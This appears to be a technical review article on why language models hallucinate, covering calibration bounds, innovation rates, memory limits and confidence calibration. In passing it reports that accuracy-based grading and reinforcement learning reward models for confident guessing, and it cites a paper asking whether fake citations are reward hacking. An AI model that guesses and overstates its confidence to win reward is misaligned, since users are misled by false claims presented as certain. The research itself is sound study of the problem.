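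For birthdays, the second term is 2/364, or 0.005. The third term is 0.12 for a million examples and 0.005 for a billion. With a singleton rate of 0.20 and $\delta=0$, a calibrated model therefore errs at least 8 percent of the time in the first case and at least 19 percent in the second. The theorem also has a matching upper limit. There is an efficient way to build a calibrated model whose error rate is at most

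$$\text{sr}-\frac{\text{sr}}{\max_c|E_c|+1}+\frac{13}{\sqrt N}$$

For a billion birthday examples, this is 20 percent, so the lower bound is nearly as high as it can be.

The model that achieves this upper limit also shows why adding examples of "I don't know" to the training data wouldn't solve the problem. It memorizes every answer it has seen. For a question with no answer in its data, it abstains as often as the source does and otherwise picks an answer at random. If people who write about birthdays give a date 90 percent of the time, the model does the same, even when it has to guess. A calibrated model copies how often people abstain, which depends on what those people know rather than on what the model has learned.

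Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in April 2026. It keeps these bounds but renumbers them, so the result on arbitrary facts changes from Theorem 2 to Theorem 3. It also expands the argument that hallucinations persist after post-training because accuracy-based grading rewards guessing.

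### Why training should make $\delta$ small

The bounds would matter little if base models were badly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue that minimizing log loss tends to make $\delta$ small. Their argument uses a special case of the reweighting that Braverman and colleagues used to correct drift, with $f$ equal to 1 for texts above the threshold and 0 for the rest. Before any reweighting, the slope of the log loss is the model's share of texts above the threshold minus the source's share. The absolute value of this slope is $\delta$. If $\delta$ isn't zero, training could still lower the log loss by making texts above the threshold more or less likely.

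However, the incentive is weak. Suppose 70 percent of the model's texts are above the threshold, compared with 60 percent of the source's, so $\delta=0.1$. The best correction multiplies the weight of the texts above the threshold by 0.64 and lowers log loss by only 0.023 nats per text. For an answer that is a single date, training could plausibly detect a reduction of this size. For a document of 1,000 tokens, the reduction is only 0.00002 nats per token. A model could therefore have very low log loss per token and still be miscalibrated enough to lower the floor by 10 percentage points.

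The argument also assumes that the model can make the correction. Kalai and colleagues say that this holds for any class of models powerful enough to approximate the reweighting. But the reweighting depends on the probability of a complete text, so a model that writes one token at a time would have to predict whether the finished text will be above the threshold. This is easy for a birthday in a fixed format, but for a long document it requires the same kind of lookahead that makes the exact correction for drift take so much computation.

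Their empirical evidence also comes from short answers, which GPT-4 gave on a multiple-choice exam before reinforcement learning. The case for small $\delta$ is therefore good for short factual answers but much less certain for long texts.

### Falsehoods the bound doesn't explain

The floor applies separately to each type of fact, so a model might have to invent half of its lunch reports but none of its national capitals, which appear many times in the training data. When the singleton rate is zero, the floor is zero or negative, and calibration alone doesn't force any errors. Kalai and Vempala show that considering several types at once changes only the small terms. With ten types in the earlier example, those terms add up to 0.010 instead of 0.0065.

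This leaves out some of the best-known hallucinations. In 2023, a US court fined lawyers $5,000 after they submitted legal research with cases that ChatGPT had invented. When Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation in 2025, all three gave the wrong title and year. Publications usually appear in many places, including catalogs, CVs and reference lists, so their singleton rate should be low. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be the cause, since a model's parameters must also store many other kinds of information. If so, consulting a database could prevent these errors, even if it contained only facts from the training data.

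Other explanations are possible. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues identify both a lack of ability and a reward for guessing as causes of hallucination, but don't separate their effects empirically. The theorem can't separate them either, because made-up citations are mostly outside its scope.

Facts that follow a rule can also be exempt from the bound. A model that has learned how to compare numbers can correctly write that 572 is less than 120,523 even if no one has written it before. But the model has to be able to apply the rule. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten attempts. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models represent the task, since language models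 process tokens such as "EEP" instead of single letters. Some rules are also too hard to compute. Decryption follows a precise rule, but if the encryption is secure, no efficient program can apply that rule without the key.

The third exception is a model that exactly equals the true distribution. It is perfectly calibrated, and it never states a falsehood if the source doesn't. "Calibrated language models must hallucinate" is therefore not true of every calibrated distribution. The theorem is about what an algorithm can learn from a limited number of documents. For any particular world, some model gets right every fact missing from the training data, but an algorithm can't identify that model from the training data.

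The theorem is also narrower than some other claims that hallucination is inevitable. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes proofs, including a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues, that no computable model can learn every true function or verify every truth. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) objects that Xu and colleagues count any error as a hallucination, and that their formal setting doesn't account for the many ways to express the same meaning.

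The first objection has little force against Kalai and Vempala, who count only plausible falsehoods. They avoid the second by defining calibration over facts instead of sentences. The second objection has more force against the 2025 theorem on arbitrary facts, which assumes a single wording for each answer. Kalai and colleagues reply that allowing several wordings would probably lead to more hallucinations, but they don't prove it.

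### When facts can be inferred

The most important assumption is that the model can't tell which unseen facts are likely to be true. Mild violations change the bound only slightly. For example, a person eats only one lunch a day, so a report of one lunch rules out any other lunch for that person that day. If the training data cover half of all lunches, the remaining candidates are about twice as likely to be true as the average unseen report. Kalai and Vempala allow for this with a factor that multiplies the third term of their bound. In the earlier example, this would double that term from 0.0003 to 0.0006.

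Predictable lunches are a bigger problem. If someone eats the same lunch every day, a model can infer their next lunch without having seen a report of it. Suppose the singleton rate is 0.20, but half of the missing mass consists of lunches that the model can infer. The floor is then about 10 percent, not 20. Kalai and Vempala handle this by leaving predictable eaters' lunches out of the set of arbitrary facts. This keeps the theorem correct but makes it harder to apply, because someone has to decide which facts are arbitrary before counting the singletons.

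Facts can also overlap. If Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday, then she has eaten at Salumeria. Real documents also contain many facts, and Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that this could make hallucination less likely than in their setting.

Das and Srivastava note that a "fact" in this framework is anything the source has some chance of producing. If a model trained on samples of Wikipedia writes a true statement that Wikipedia would never contain, it is a hallucination under this definition. Kalai and Vempala say that a separate definition of truth would complicate the notation without changing the results.

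### When users ask questions or the model can search

The 2025 theorem covers prompts, but only if users ask the same mix of questions as the training data. The singleton rate is a lower bound on the average error rate over that mix, not on the error rate for any particular user. A user who asks only about celebrities may never get a wrong birthday, while one who asks only about people whose birthdays are missing from the training data will get a wrong one 364 times out of 365 if the model guesses at random. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be even higher when the mix of questions changes, but the celebrity example shows that they can also be lower.

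Prompts can also supply the facts. A model that summarizes a document doesn't need to remember what the document contains, and a program can in principle check the summary against it. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no statistical reason for a model to misstate a source in its prompt. Other prompts may have no factual continuation at all because they concern something that doesn't exist. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a text that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named".

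Search weakens the floor more generally. The theorem on arbitrary facts assumes the model has only its training examples, so an answer missing from them is unknown. If a model can look up nine out of ten missing birthdays and reads the results correctly, a floor of 20 percent falls to about 2 percent. The general inequality for classifiers still holds but is less restrictive, because search also helps the classifier recognize valid answers.

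Kalai and colleagues agree that search reduces hallucinations but warn that it doesn't eliminate them. Search doesn't help a model count letters, and it can fail to find an answer. Some birthdays aren't listed anywhere, so a model that answers questions about them as often as people do will still have to guess.

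## Would a model that gave up calibration stop stating falsehoods?

A model can avoid falsehoods by giving up calibration, but most ways of giving it up don't help, and some make falsehoods more common. The effect depends on how much probability the model gives to statements that weren't in its training data.

### Two models that never err

The two error-free models described earlier, one that only recites true training documents and one that always answers "I don't know", are both badly miscalibrated. In the lunch example with a singleton rate of 0.20, the reciting model assigns zero probability to the roughly 20 percent of future reports that are new. Its miscalibration is therefore at least about 0.20, which is enough to reduce Kalai and Vempala's lower bound on hallucination to zero. Users could also learn from it only what they could find by searching the training data.

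The model that always abstains is even less useful, since it withholds even facts that appear a thousand times in its training data. If people who write about birthdays give a date 90 percent of the time, this model has a $\delta$ of 0.9, where $\delta$ is the measure of miscalibration in the 2025 theorem of Kalai and colleagues. A model that never errs doesn't have to be that miscalibrated. With a singleton rate of 0.20 and small terms that add up to 0.01, the theorem requires a $\delta$ of only 0.19.

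Miscalibration doesn't guarantee accuracy, however, because it measures the size of a mismatch and not its direction. Suppose a calibrated model gives 80 percent of its probability to reports from its training data and 20 percent to unseen reports, practically all of which are false. Moving ten percentage points of probability can have three different effects:

| Change | Miscalibration | False reports |
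|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20% |
| From unseen reports to seen ones | 0.1 | 10% |
| From some seen reports to others | 0.1 | 20% |
| From seen reports to unseen ones | 0.1 | 30% |

Kalai and Vempala's bound is about 10 percent in each of the last three rows, but only one of the three models has a rate that low.

### Saying anything new

Das and Srivastava replace calibration with a simpler property that, unlike calibration, tracks direction. They say a model *innovates* if it gives nonzero probability to statements outside its training data. Let $U$ be the set of these unseen statements and $H$ the set of false ones. If $g$ is the model's distribution, its innovation rate is $g(U)$ and its hallucination rate is $g(H)$.

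All the training data are true, so every false statement is unseen, and a model that hallucinates must also innovate. To show the reverse, that a model that innovates almost certainly hallucinates, Das and Srivastava keep two of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions. At most $K$ statements are true, and given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Each statement in the unseen set $U$ is then true with probability at most $K/|U|$. With two million true lunch reports and a trillion unseen ones, this bound is two in a million. A model that gives any probability to even one unseen report therefore has at least a 99.9998 percent chance of having a hallucination rate above zero.

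They also bound the rate itself. With a probability of at least $1-\eta$,

$$g(H)\ \ge\ g(U)\left(1-\frac{K}{\eta\,|U|}\right)$$

For $\eta=0.01$, the factor in brackets is 0.9998, so a model that writes unseen reports 5 percent of the time states falsehoods at least 4.999 percent of the time, whether or not it is calibrated. This holds because, on average, at most a share $K/|U|$ of the model's innovation can go to true statements, and Markov's inequality turns this average into a guarantee.

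This bound guarantees nothing when $\eta$ is as small as $K/|U|$. For that case, Das and Srivastava prove a much weaker one, $g(H)\ge g(U)/(K+1)$, in two cases. If no unseen statement receives more than $1/(K+1)$ of the model's innovation, the true statements can't receive all of it, because there are at most $K$ of them. If some statement receives more, it is almost certainly false. With two million facts and an innovation rate of 5 percent, this guarantees a rate of false statements of only 0.0000025 percent, so it shows little more than that the rate isn't zero.

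Neither bound depends on the number of training documents, $n$. Under the same two assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's bound weakens as $n$ grows, which might suggest that enough data could eliminate hallucination. Their bound depends on $n$ because averaging within groups, as calibration does, can move probability from unseen statements to as many as $n$ seen ones. Das and Srivastava avoid this step by starting from the innovation rate, which a developer can measure by sampling from the model and checking the samples against the training data. More data can still reduce falsehoods in this setting, but only by lowering the innovation rate.

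The averaging problem returns when they translate their result back into missing mass. In the worst case, a group contains one unseen fact and all the seen ones, so the unseen fact keeps only about $1/(K+1)$ of its frequency, which is why their missing-mass bound is so small.

The link between innovation and hallucination also depends heavily on the assumption that the model can't tell which unseen statements are true. For example, a correct sum that nobody has written down before is an innovation but not a falsehood. Das and Srivastava tested a case with some structure by training n-gram models on 2,350 short customer reviews. They labeled about 900 generated texts by hand and had four language models judge the output. The hallucination rate closely followed the innovation rate for every judge, but the judges decided only whether a text could be a review, not whether it was true.

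### Covering a language without leaving it

Calibration leads to innovation because a calibrated model gives every true statement some probability. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) call this requirement *breadth* and study it alone, without requiring the probabilities to match any frequencies. A "language" in their setting is an infinite set of valid strings, and the model knows only that the target is on a list of candidate languages. As it sees more and more valid strings, the model should eventually be able to produce every unseen valid string and no invalid ones.

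For example, suppose the strings are whole numbers. The target is either all whole numbers, including negative ones, or all whole numbers from some lowest value up. The smallest number in the training data is −7. If the model gives −8 any probability, it may produce an invalid string, but if it gives −8 none, it may leave out a valid one. More data may include lower numbers, but it can never prove that nothing below them is valid. A model could avoid errors forever by writing only numbers no lower than the smallest in its data, but if the target is all whole numbers, it will always leave out infinitely many.

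Kalavasis and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. If no learner could eventually identify the right language from valid examples alone, no model that writes one token at a time can achieve both validity and breadth. Later work extended the result to other kinds of models. Kleinberg and Mullainathan had shown earlier in 2024 that validity alone is always achievable when the candidate languages can be put in a list.

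This theorem requires breadth instead of calibration, and it assumes that valid examples can't identify the target language. The conflict persists with unlimited data, whereas the missing mass of a finite set of facts eventually shrinks to zero. But the theorem sets no minimum error rate, so a model that produces an invalid string once in $10^{30}$ attempts fails the test even though no user would ever notice.

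Examples of invalid strings remove the conflict between validity and breadth, because an invalid example such as −8 rules out every candidate language that contains it. Kalavasis and colleagues show that with both valid and invalid examples, the two goals are compatible for every list of candidates, and they take this as support for human feedback in post-training. The support is limited because the underlying result, proved by Gold in 1967, assumes that every string eventually appears with a correct label, and human feedback covers only a tiny share of what a model could write.

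A weaker form of breadth is achievable without such examples. Kleinberg and Wei rank the valid strings by plausibility and measure what share of them the model eventually produces. They found an algorithm that eventually stops making errors and still covers half of the valid strings. No algorithm can guarantee more, because an opponent who chooses the order of the training examples can supply the other half first.

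Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, add deadlines, so that the $i$-th most plausible string counts only if the model produces it by a certain time. For some collections of languages, if an algorithm eventually stops making errors, the share of strings it covers on time keeps dropping toward zero, however generous the deadlines are. In those cases, a model has to keep stating occasional falsehoods to reach plausible new statements reasonably soon. If the algorithm may keep making errors at an ever lower rate, it can again cover half of the strings on time, as long as the deadlines grow faster than in proportion to $i$. With a deadline of $i^2$, it needs somewhat more than $\sqrt{t}$ errors in its first $t$ outputs, or on the order of 1,000 in the first million.

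Giving up breadth doesn't always improve accuracy, though. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) allow an algorithm to keep making errors indefinitely and measure the share of its outputs that are wrong. For any error rate above zero, they construct a collection of languages on which an algorithm can achieve that rate but no lower one, even if it covers almost none of the target. They can also set the maximum achievable breadth for the same collection at any level up to one half, and allowing more errors doesn't raise it.

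Panigrahi and colleagues assume nothing about probabilities. Their results rely instead on a collection of candidate languages too large to put in even an infinite list. For any collection that can be listed, some algorithm makes only finitely many errors, so these results are further from practical models than the others. They also point out that an algorithm can lower its error rate by repeating a few correct strings, even if most of the different strings it produces are wrong. They therefore prove similar results for algorithms that never repeat a string.

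### Running out of memory

Suppose a model has seen every fact, so it can safely reject anything unfamiliar. Missing mass then causes no errors, and breadth doesn't require guessing. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, show that a model with limited memory still accepts falsehoods. Their result assumes limited storage and training on log loss instead of calibration.

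They treat the model as a judge that gives each possible claim a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be a fact. The facts have no pattern and are very rare among possible claims. Let $\mu_K$ be the distribution of scores for facts and $\mu_N$ the distribution for false claims. The least memory that can produce these scores is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu_K\,\|\,\mu_N)\ \text{bits per fact}$$

if the logarithm has base 2. Separating the two distributions more sharply takes more memory.

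For a given amount of memory, the scores with the lowest log loss give all facts the same high score and most false claims a score of zero, but a share $q$ of false claims receive the same score as the facts. This requires $\log_2(1/q)$ bits of memory per fact. Bloom filters, which are data structures that test whether an item is in a set, behave similarly. Roughly, such a structure can store a short code for each fact and accept any claim whose code matches. With a 10-bit code, about 1 in 1,024 false claims matches by chance.

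With a million true lunch reports and a trillion false ones, a model that stores 10 bits per fact would accept about a billion false reports. Storing the true reports exactly would take only about 21 bits per fact. Any threshold on the scores that keeps the true reports also keeps the false ones the model accepted.

These scores can be calibrated. If training gives facts and false claims equal weight, the best score for the shared group is $1/(1+q)$, or 0.999, which is correct for test questions with the same balance. But if someone picked claims at random from all trillion, only about 0.1 percent of those scored 0.999 would be true. Confidence calibration on a balanced test is therefore weak evidence of how a model treats the much larger number of falsehoods it could be asked about.

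Forgetting some facts can reduce the errors dramatically. If a yes-or-no judge wrongly rejects a share $a$ of facts and wrongly accepts a share $b$ of false claims, the memory needed is

$$(1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{b}+a\log_2\frac{a}{1-b}\ \text{bits per fact}$$

With 10 bits, $b$ is about one in a thousand when $a=0$ and about one in four million when $a=\tfrac12$. In the second case, the model in effect uses 20 bits on each of half the facts and none on the rest. Training on log loss doesn't lead to this solution, because log loss heavily penalizes a low score for a true claim. At least when the number of possible claims is unlimited, $b$ can't reach zero unless the model rejects everything or has unlimited memory.

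Guo and Li tested the predicted pattern by training small transformers to recognize 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. Some false strings received scores as high as the true ones, and the models used about 12 percent more memory to separate the two groups than the theorem's minimum. They also fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-2B on 10,000 made-up ID numbers or real ISBNs, the codes that identify books. Across twelve runs, memory use was 14 to 22 percent above the minimum. Giving true strings more weight in training improved recall but sharply increased the number of false strings accepted.

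These models judged claims rather than writing text. It is also hard to know how much of a large model's memory is used for any one kind of fact. The Qwen model stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trainable parameter, compared with about 2 bits for the transformers trained from scratch. Still, the theorem supports Kalai and Vempala's suggestion that limited capacity causes errors about facts that appear many times in the training data.

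### Adding miscalibration on purpose

Miao and Kearns tried to move probability in the helpful direction by repeating some training examples. The repeats make the model overconfident in the repeated facts, but the missing mass stays the same because the repeats don't change what the source would produce next.

The first experiments used bigram models trained on 5,000 movie facts. After training, the researchers picked some of the facts and added one to the count of every word pair in them. Doing this for 312 facts, about 6 percent of the data, halved the hallucination rate in some cases, with the largest effects at high singleton rates. Doing it for all the facts had no effect, because doubling every count leaves the probabilities unchanged.

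The researchers then fine-tuned four older language models on 10,000 made-up biographies, each with seven attributes such as a birth date, a college and an employer. In one experiment, the singleton rate was 27.65 percent. Two-thirds of the way through training, the researchers started repeating 5 percent of the examples ten times each. The hallucination rate of Google's T5-Small fell by roughly 40 percent.

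Miao and Kearns also prompted the model for specific facts, such as a person's birthday. After they introduced the repeats, its accuracy stayed about the same, while a model that continued ordinary training kept improving. They describe the method as preserving accuracy, which is true compared with when they introduced the repeats, but the model ended up less accurate than the one that continued ordinary training.

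The result also doesn't carry over well to the type of model common today. T5 has separate networks to read input and write output, whereas GPT-2, like most current chat models, uses one network for both. In two versions of GPT-2, repeating examples late in training increased hallucination, while repeating them early reduced it by only 8 to 10 percent. Repeating them at both stages had little effect on any of the four models.

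Miao and Kearns warn that a model may also become biased toward the repeated facts. For a rough sense of how strong this bias could be, suppose a model gives 20 percent of its probability to unseen statements, 4 percent to a chosen set of facts and 76 percent to other facts. If repetition multiplies the weight of the chosen facts by ten, the share of unseen statements falls to about 15 percent, but the share of the chosen facts rises to 29 percent. The model makes fewer false statements mainly because it repeats the chosen facts more often.

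Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, repeated the bigram experiment with made-up facts about who ate what and where. Of 25,000 possible statements, 2,000 were true, and the models trained on 200 examples. Repeating selected examples ten times reduced hallucination only modestly, and more repetition didn't always reduce it further. But 8 percent of possible statements were true, so this setting is far from one in which falsehoods vastly outnumber facts.

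They compared this with differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise during training to limit how much a model can reveal about any one example. In the bigram models, they added noise to the count of every possible word pair, including pairs that never occurred in the data. Hallucination rose steadily with the amount of noise. Both methods make a model miscalibrated, but repetition concentrates probability on known facts, while noise spreads some of it over combinations absent from the training data.

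Ramesh and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger models. They fine-tuned the open model GPT-J 6B on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, had it write articles on given topics, and measured the percentage of its claims that the real articles supported. A smaller privacy budget means stricter privacy and more noise.

| Privacy budget | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (no noise) | 37.7% | 56.1% |
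| 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

The models trained with noise also spread their probability over more tokens, yet on many science topics they had a lower perplexity than the model trained without noise. A model can therefore predict human text on a topic better and still write less accurately about it.

These results are weaker evidence about calibration than the bigram experiment, because Ramesh and colleagues didn't measure generative calibration in the larger models. Noise also prevents models from learning facts. In a separate test, GPT-2 learned none of a set of made-up facts under privacy budgets of 13 or less, even those that appeared 900 times during training. Some of the extra falsehoods probably come from this failure to learn rather than from the flatter distribution.

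### Losing true statements along with false ones

A model that makes fewer new statements also makes fewer discoveries. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They suppose that each statement in a small unseen group, the *frontier*, has a substantial chance of being true, between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A model can then expect to make between $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ and $\beta/(1-\beta)$ discoveries for each falsehood it states from the frontier. If the chances lie between 20 and 50 percent, it can expect between one discovery per four falsehoods and one per falsehood.

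Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, open models from OpenAI and Google. One task was to propose the chemical formula of a material with given properties, and the other was to propose changes to DNA sequences. For the materials task, they trained the models on a database from November 2024 and tested them on materials that first appeared in a version from September 2025. They varied the singleton rate from 0 to 100 percent, counting a combination of elements, such as iron and oxygen, as a singleton if it appeared in only one training example.

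In both tasks, the models found more of the correct answers as the singleton rate rose. For materials from the same period as the training data, the researchers also measured gpt-oss-20b's wrong answers outside the training data, and these increased too. The researchers built the training sets themselves, so the experiment shows what happens when singletons become more common, but not how common they are in the text developers use for pretraining. An answer counted as wrong may also not be false, because a different formula might have the requested properties.

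A higher singleton rate usually means more varied data, which could explain the discoveries. To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues always drew 10,000 examples from the same 5,000 combinations of elements and varied how many combinations appeared once. Discoveries still increased with the singleton rate. This rules out the number of combinations as the cause, but not the distribution of the other examples, which also changed. With no singletons, each combination had two examples. At the highest singleton rate, 40 percent, 4,000 combinations had one example and the other 1,000 had six each.

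Another experiment shows that miscalibration can reduce the number of discoveries a model makes. The researchers trained gpt-oss-20b on the same materials data three or five times instead of once in the second stage of training. Its calibration error grew with the singleton rate, and more singletons no longer led to more discoveries. Repeated training helped when the singleton rate was low, but when the rate was high, the model trained once made the most discoveries.

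Miscalibration therefore reduces falsehoods when it moves probability from unseen statements to known facts or to "I don't know". It increases them when it spreads probability over more unseen statements, as noise does, and has no effect on them when it only moves probability among known facts. Where some unseen statements can be inferred, the effect also depends on which ones lose probability. Suppose a model gives 10 percent of its probability to frontier statements, 30 percent of which are true, and another 10 percent to unseen statements that are almost all false. Its output is then a discovery 3 percent of the time and a falsehood 17 percent of the time. Moving the second 10 percent to known facts lowers falsehoods to 7 percent and keeps every discovery, while moving the first 10 percent instead lowers them only to 10 percent and loses every discovery. Both changes produce a miscalibration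 of 0.1, but the better one is possible only if the model can distinguish which of its new statements are more likely to be true.

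## Can a model's confidence be calibrated while its answers stay true and useful?

To withhold doubtful statements, a model needs a way to identify them, usually a confidence score for each answer. A system that answers only when the score is high can avoid most falsehoods, even if the scores come from a base model that would have to make some facts up. But it also withholds some true answers. How many depends on how well the scores separate true answers from false ones, which calibration doesn't measure.

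### Reading confidence from a model

On a multiple-choice question, a single token contains the whole answer. If the model gives "B" a probability of 0.8, its confidence in B is 80 percent.

For open questions, a common measure of confidence is agreement, the share of sampled answers that have the most common meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues sample 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, and for most non-mathematical questions they use another language model to group the answers by meaning. This takes about 50 times as much computation as generating a single answer.

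Asking a model to state its confidence takes less computation. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) uses a follow-up prompt that requests a whole number between 0 and 100. However, the model generates this number as text, and ordinary training does not force it to match the model's probabilities or accuracy. Hu and colleagues cite a study of SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, in which every model's stated confidence exceeded its accuracy.

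They also distinguish confidence in one answer from uncertainty over all possible answers. A model may split its samples evenly between two dates, or give half to one date and spread the rest over fifty others. Its top answer has 50 percent confidence in both cases, but in the first case someone checking that answer has only one alternative to consider.

### Computing calibration error

The standard measure is the *expected calibration error*. One sorts the answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

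$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\left|\mathrm{accuracy}_b-\mathrm{confidence}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $n$ is the total. For example, suppose a model answers 1,000 questions:

| Average confidence | Questions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 340 | 85% | 10 points | 4.0 |
| 75% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 5 points | 1.5 |
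| 55% | 200 | 120 | 60% | 5 points | 1.0 |
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0 points | 0 |

The calibration error is 6.5 percentage points. If all 1,000 questions were in one group, it would be 4.5 points, because the model's underconfidence in the third row would partly cancel its overconfidence in the first two.

A very small change in confidence can also cause a large change in calibration error. If a model gets half of its answers right and gives every answer a confidence of 50 percent, its calibration error is zero. If it instead gives 50.1 percent to the right answers and 49.9 percent to the wrong ones, and the error is calculated separately for each confidence value, the error jumps to 49.9 percentage points, even though the second set of scores is more useful. Nakkiran and colleagues use a smoothed version of the measure that avoids such jumps.

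Calibration error is also a poor measure of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question wrongly, state 0 percent confidence each time, and have no calibration error. A model that was always right but stated 0 percent confidence would have the largest possible calibration error.

### Why minimizing log loss tends to calibrate

Log loss is a *proper* loss, meaning its average is lowest when the predicted probability is the true one. This suggests that training on log loss should produce calibrated models. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) showed when that reasoning works.

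They begin with a predictor that gives the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabeling of its probabilities would lower its loss. For example, if the outcome occurs in 70 percent of the cases to which the predictor assigns 70 percent, no other number would give a lower average loss on those cases. If the outcome occurs in only 60 percent of them, replacing 70 with 60 lowers the loss.

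So a predictor can be far from the best possible one and still be calibrated, as long as training has found every improvement that depends only on its own output. But training can miss such improvements if the model can't represent them. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve. Half of the cases are negative, with $x$ spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are positive, with $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of a positive case is 0 percent below −1, 50 percent between −1 and 1, and 100 percent above 1. The best-fitting curve reaches about 80 percent just below $x=1$, where the true probability is 50 percent. Logistic regression can also produce a flat line at 50 percent, which would be perfectly calibrated, but that line has a higher log loss.

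A large neural network can represent many more corrections, roughly by adding a few layers. Błasiok and colleagues also proved a version for predictors that are only nearly optimal. For squared loss, this version considers gradual corrections, which change similar probabilities by similar amounts. The square of a smoothed calibration error is at most the largest reduction in loss that such a correction can achieve. If no gradual correction lowers the loss by more than 0.0025, the smoothed error is at most 0.05.

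These results concern loss on new data. Older image classifiers fitted small training sets almost perfectly, so their low training loss was a poor guide to their loss on new images, and many were badly calibrated. Language models train on so much text that their training loss stays close to their loss on new text. This plausibly explains why base models are often calibrated, but the theorem doesn't prove that ordinary training finds all the simple corrections.

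### Calibration of meaning in base models

A language model's training loss is computed on tokens, so it isn't obvious why the share of its answers that mean "Paris" should match its accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues extended the argument from tokens to meanings. They proved that a model's confidence, measured by how many of its answers agree, is perfectly calibrated exactly when log loss can't be reduced by raising or lowering the probability of its most common answer by an amount that depends only on that answer's current share.

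Suppose the most common answer has a 70 percent share on a set of questions but is right only 60 percent of the time. The same kind of reweighting as in the argument about $\delta$ would fix the error, here by multiplying the weight of every text that gives this answer by $s=0.64$. Since the model writes one token at a time, it would have to change its next-token probabilities to

$$\tilde q(w_t\mid w_{<t})\propto q(w_t\mid w_{<t})\left[1+(s-1)\,g(w_{\le t})\right]$$

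where $g(w_{\le t})$ is the chance that the text will end up giving the most common answer if the model continues from there. This is a form of the lookahead that makes drift expensive to correct. But for "What is the capital of France?" it is easy, because the model can in effect predict its answer before writing anything.

Nakkiran and colleagues expected base models to be calibrated when they can predict the distribution of their own answers from the question alone, even if they can't identify the correct answer. This part of the theory is a conjecture because it assumes that pretraining finds any correction that is easy to learn.

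More than 650 experiments largely support it, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and questions from two trivia and two mathematics datasets. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered with a word or a sentence. Calibration error didn't depend on a model's accuracy, and even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated. This undercuts the suggestion in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) that calibration may improve with scale, which was based on comparing two models on medical licensing questions. When GPT-4's confidence averaged 96 percent, it was right 93 percent of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55 percent of the time at a similar confidence.

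Base models were no longer calibrated when they reasoned step by step about mathematics. In that setting, a model often can't predict its answer before it finishes reasoning, so the easy correction is unavailable. The models were underconfident on grade-school problems. The most common answer was almost always right, but many samples gave a different one. If 60 percent of samples give the majority answer on each problem and that answer is right 98 percent of the time, the calibration error is 38 points, even though a user who takes the majority answer is wrong only 2 percent of the time.

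Nakkiran and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly by training small add-ons for Qwen2.5 base models to predict, without any reasoning, the distribution of each model's final answers. The models tended to be well calibrated where the add-ons predicted this distribution well. This is a correlation on one dataset, but question difficulty alone does not easily explain it.

### What post-training changes

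The best-known evidence is the pair of GPT-4 curves mentioned earlier, from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The curve lies close to the diagonal before reinforcement learning and moves away from it afterwards. The plots cover one model on one kind of question, and they don't identify which part of post-training caused the change.

Nakkiran and colleagues found that many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the responses people prefer. The two better-calibrated versions were both trained on log loss, which suggests that the training objective affects calibration more than instruction tuning itself does.

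Rewarding a model for correct answers leads to overconfidence, as a simple example shows. Suppose a model faces many questions with two plausible answers, and the likelier one is right 70 percent of the time. If the model gives the likelier answer with probability $a$, it is right with probability $0.7a+0.3(1-a)$. Log loss is lowest at $a=0.7$, where the model gives the likelier answer as often as that answer is right, but a single sampled answer is right only 58 percent of the time. Reward is highest at $a=1$, where the model is right 70 percent of the time, but its samples always agree, so its apparent confidence is 100 percent.

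In this example, agreement can't be calibrated while single answers are as accurate as possible. The conflict disappears if the model always gives the more likely answer and reports its confidence separately. Hu and colleagues note that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards harms calibration. Such rewards don't train a model to report its confidence accurately.

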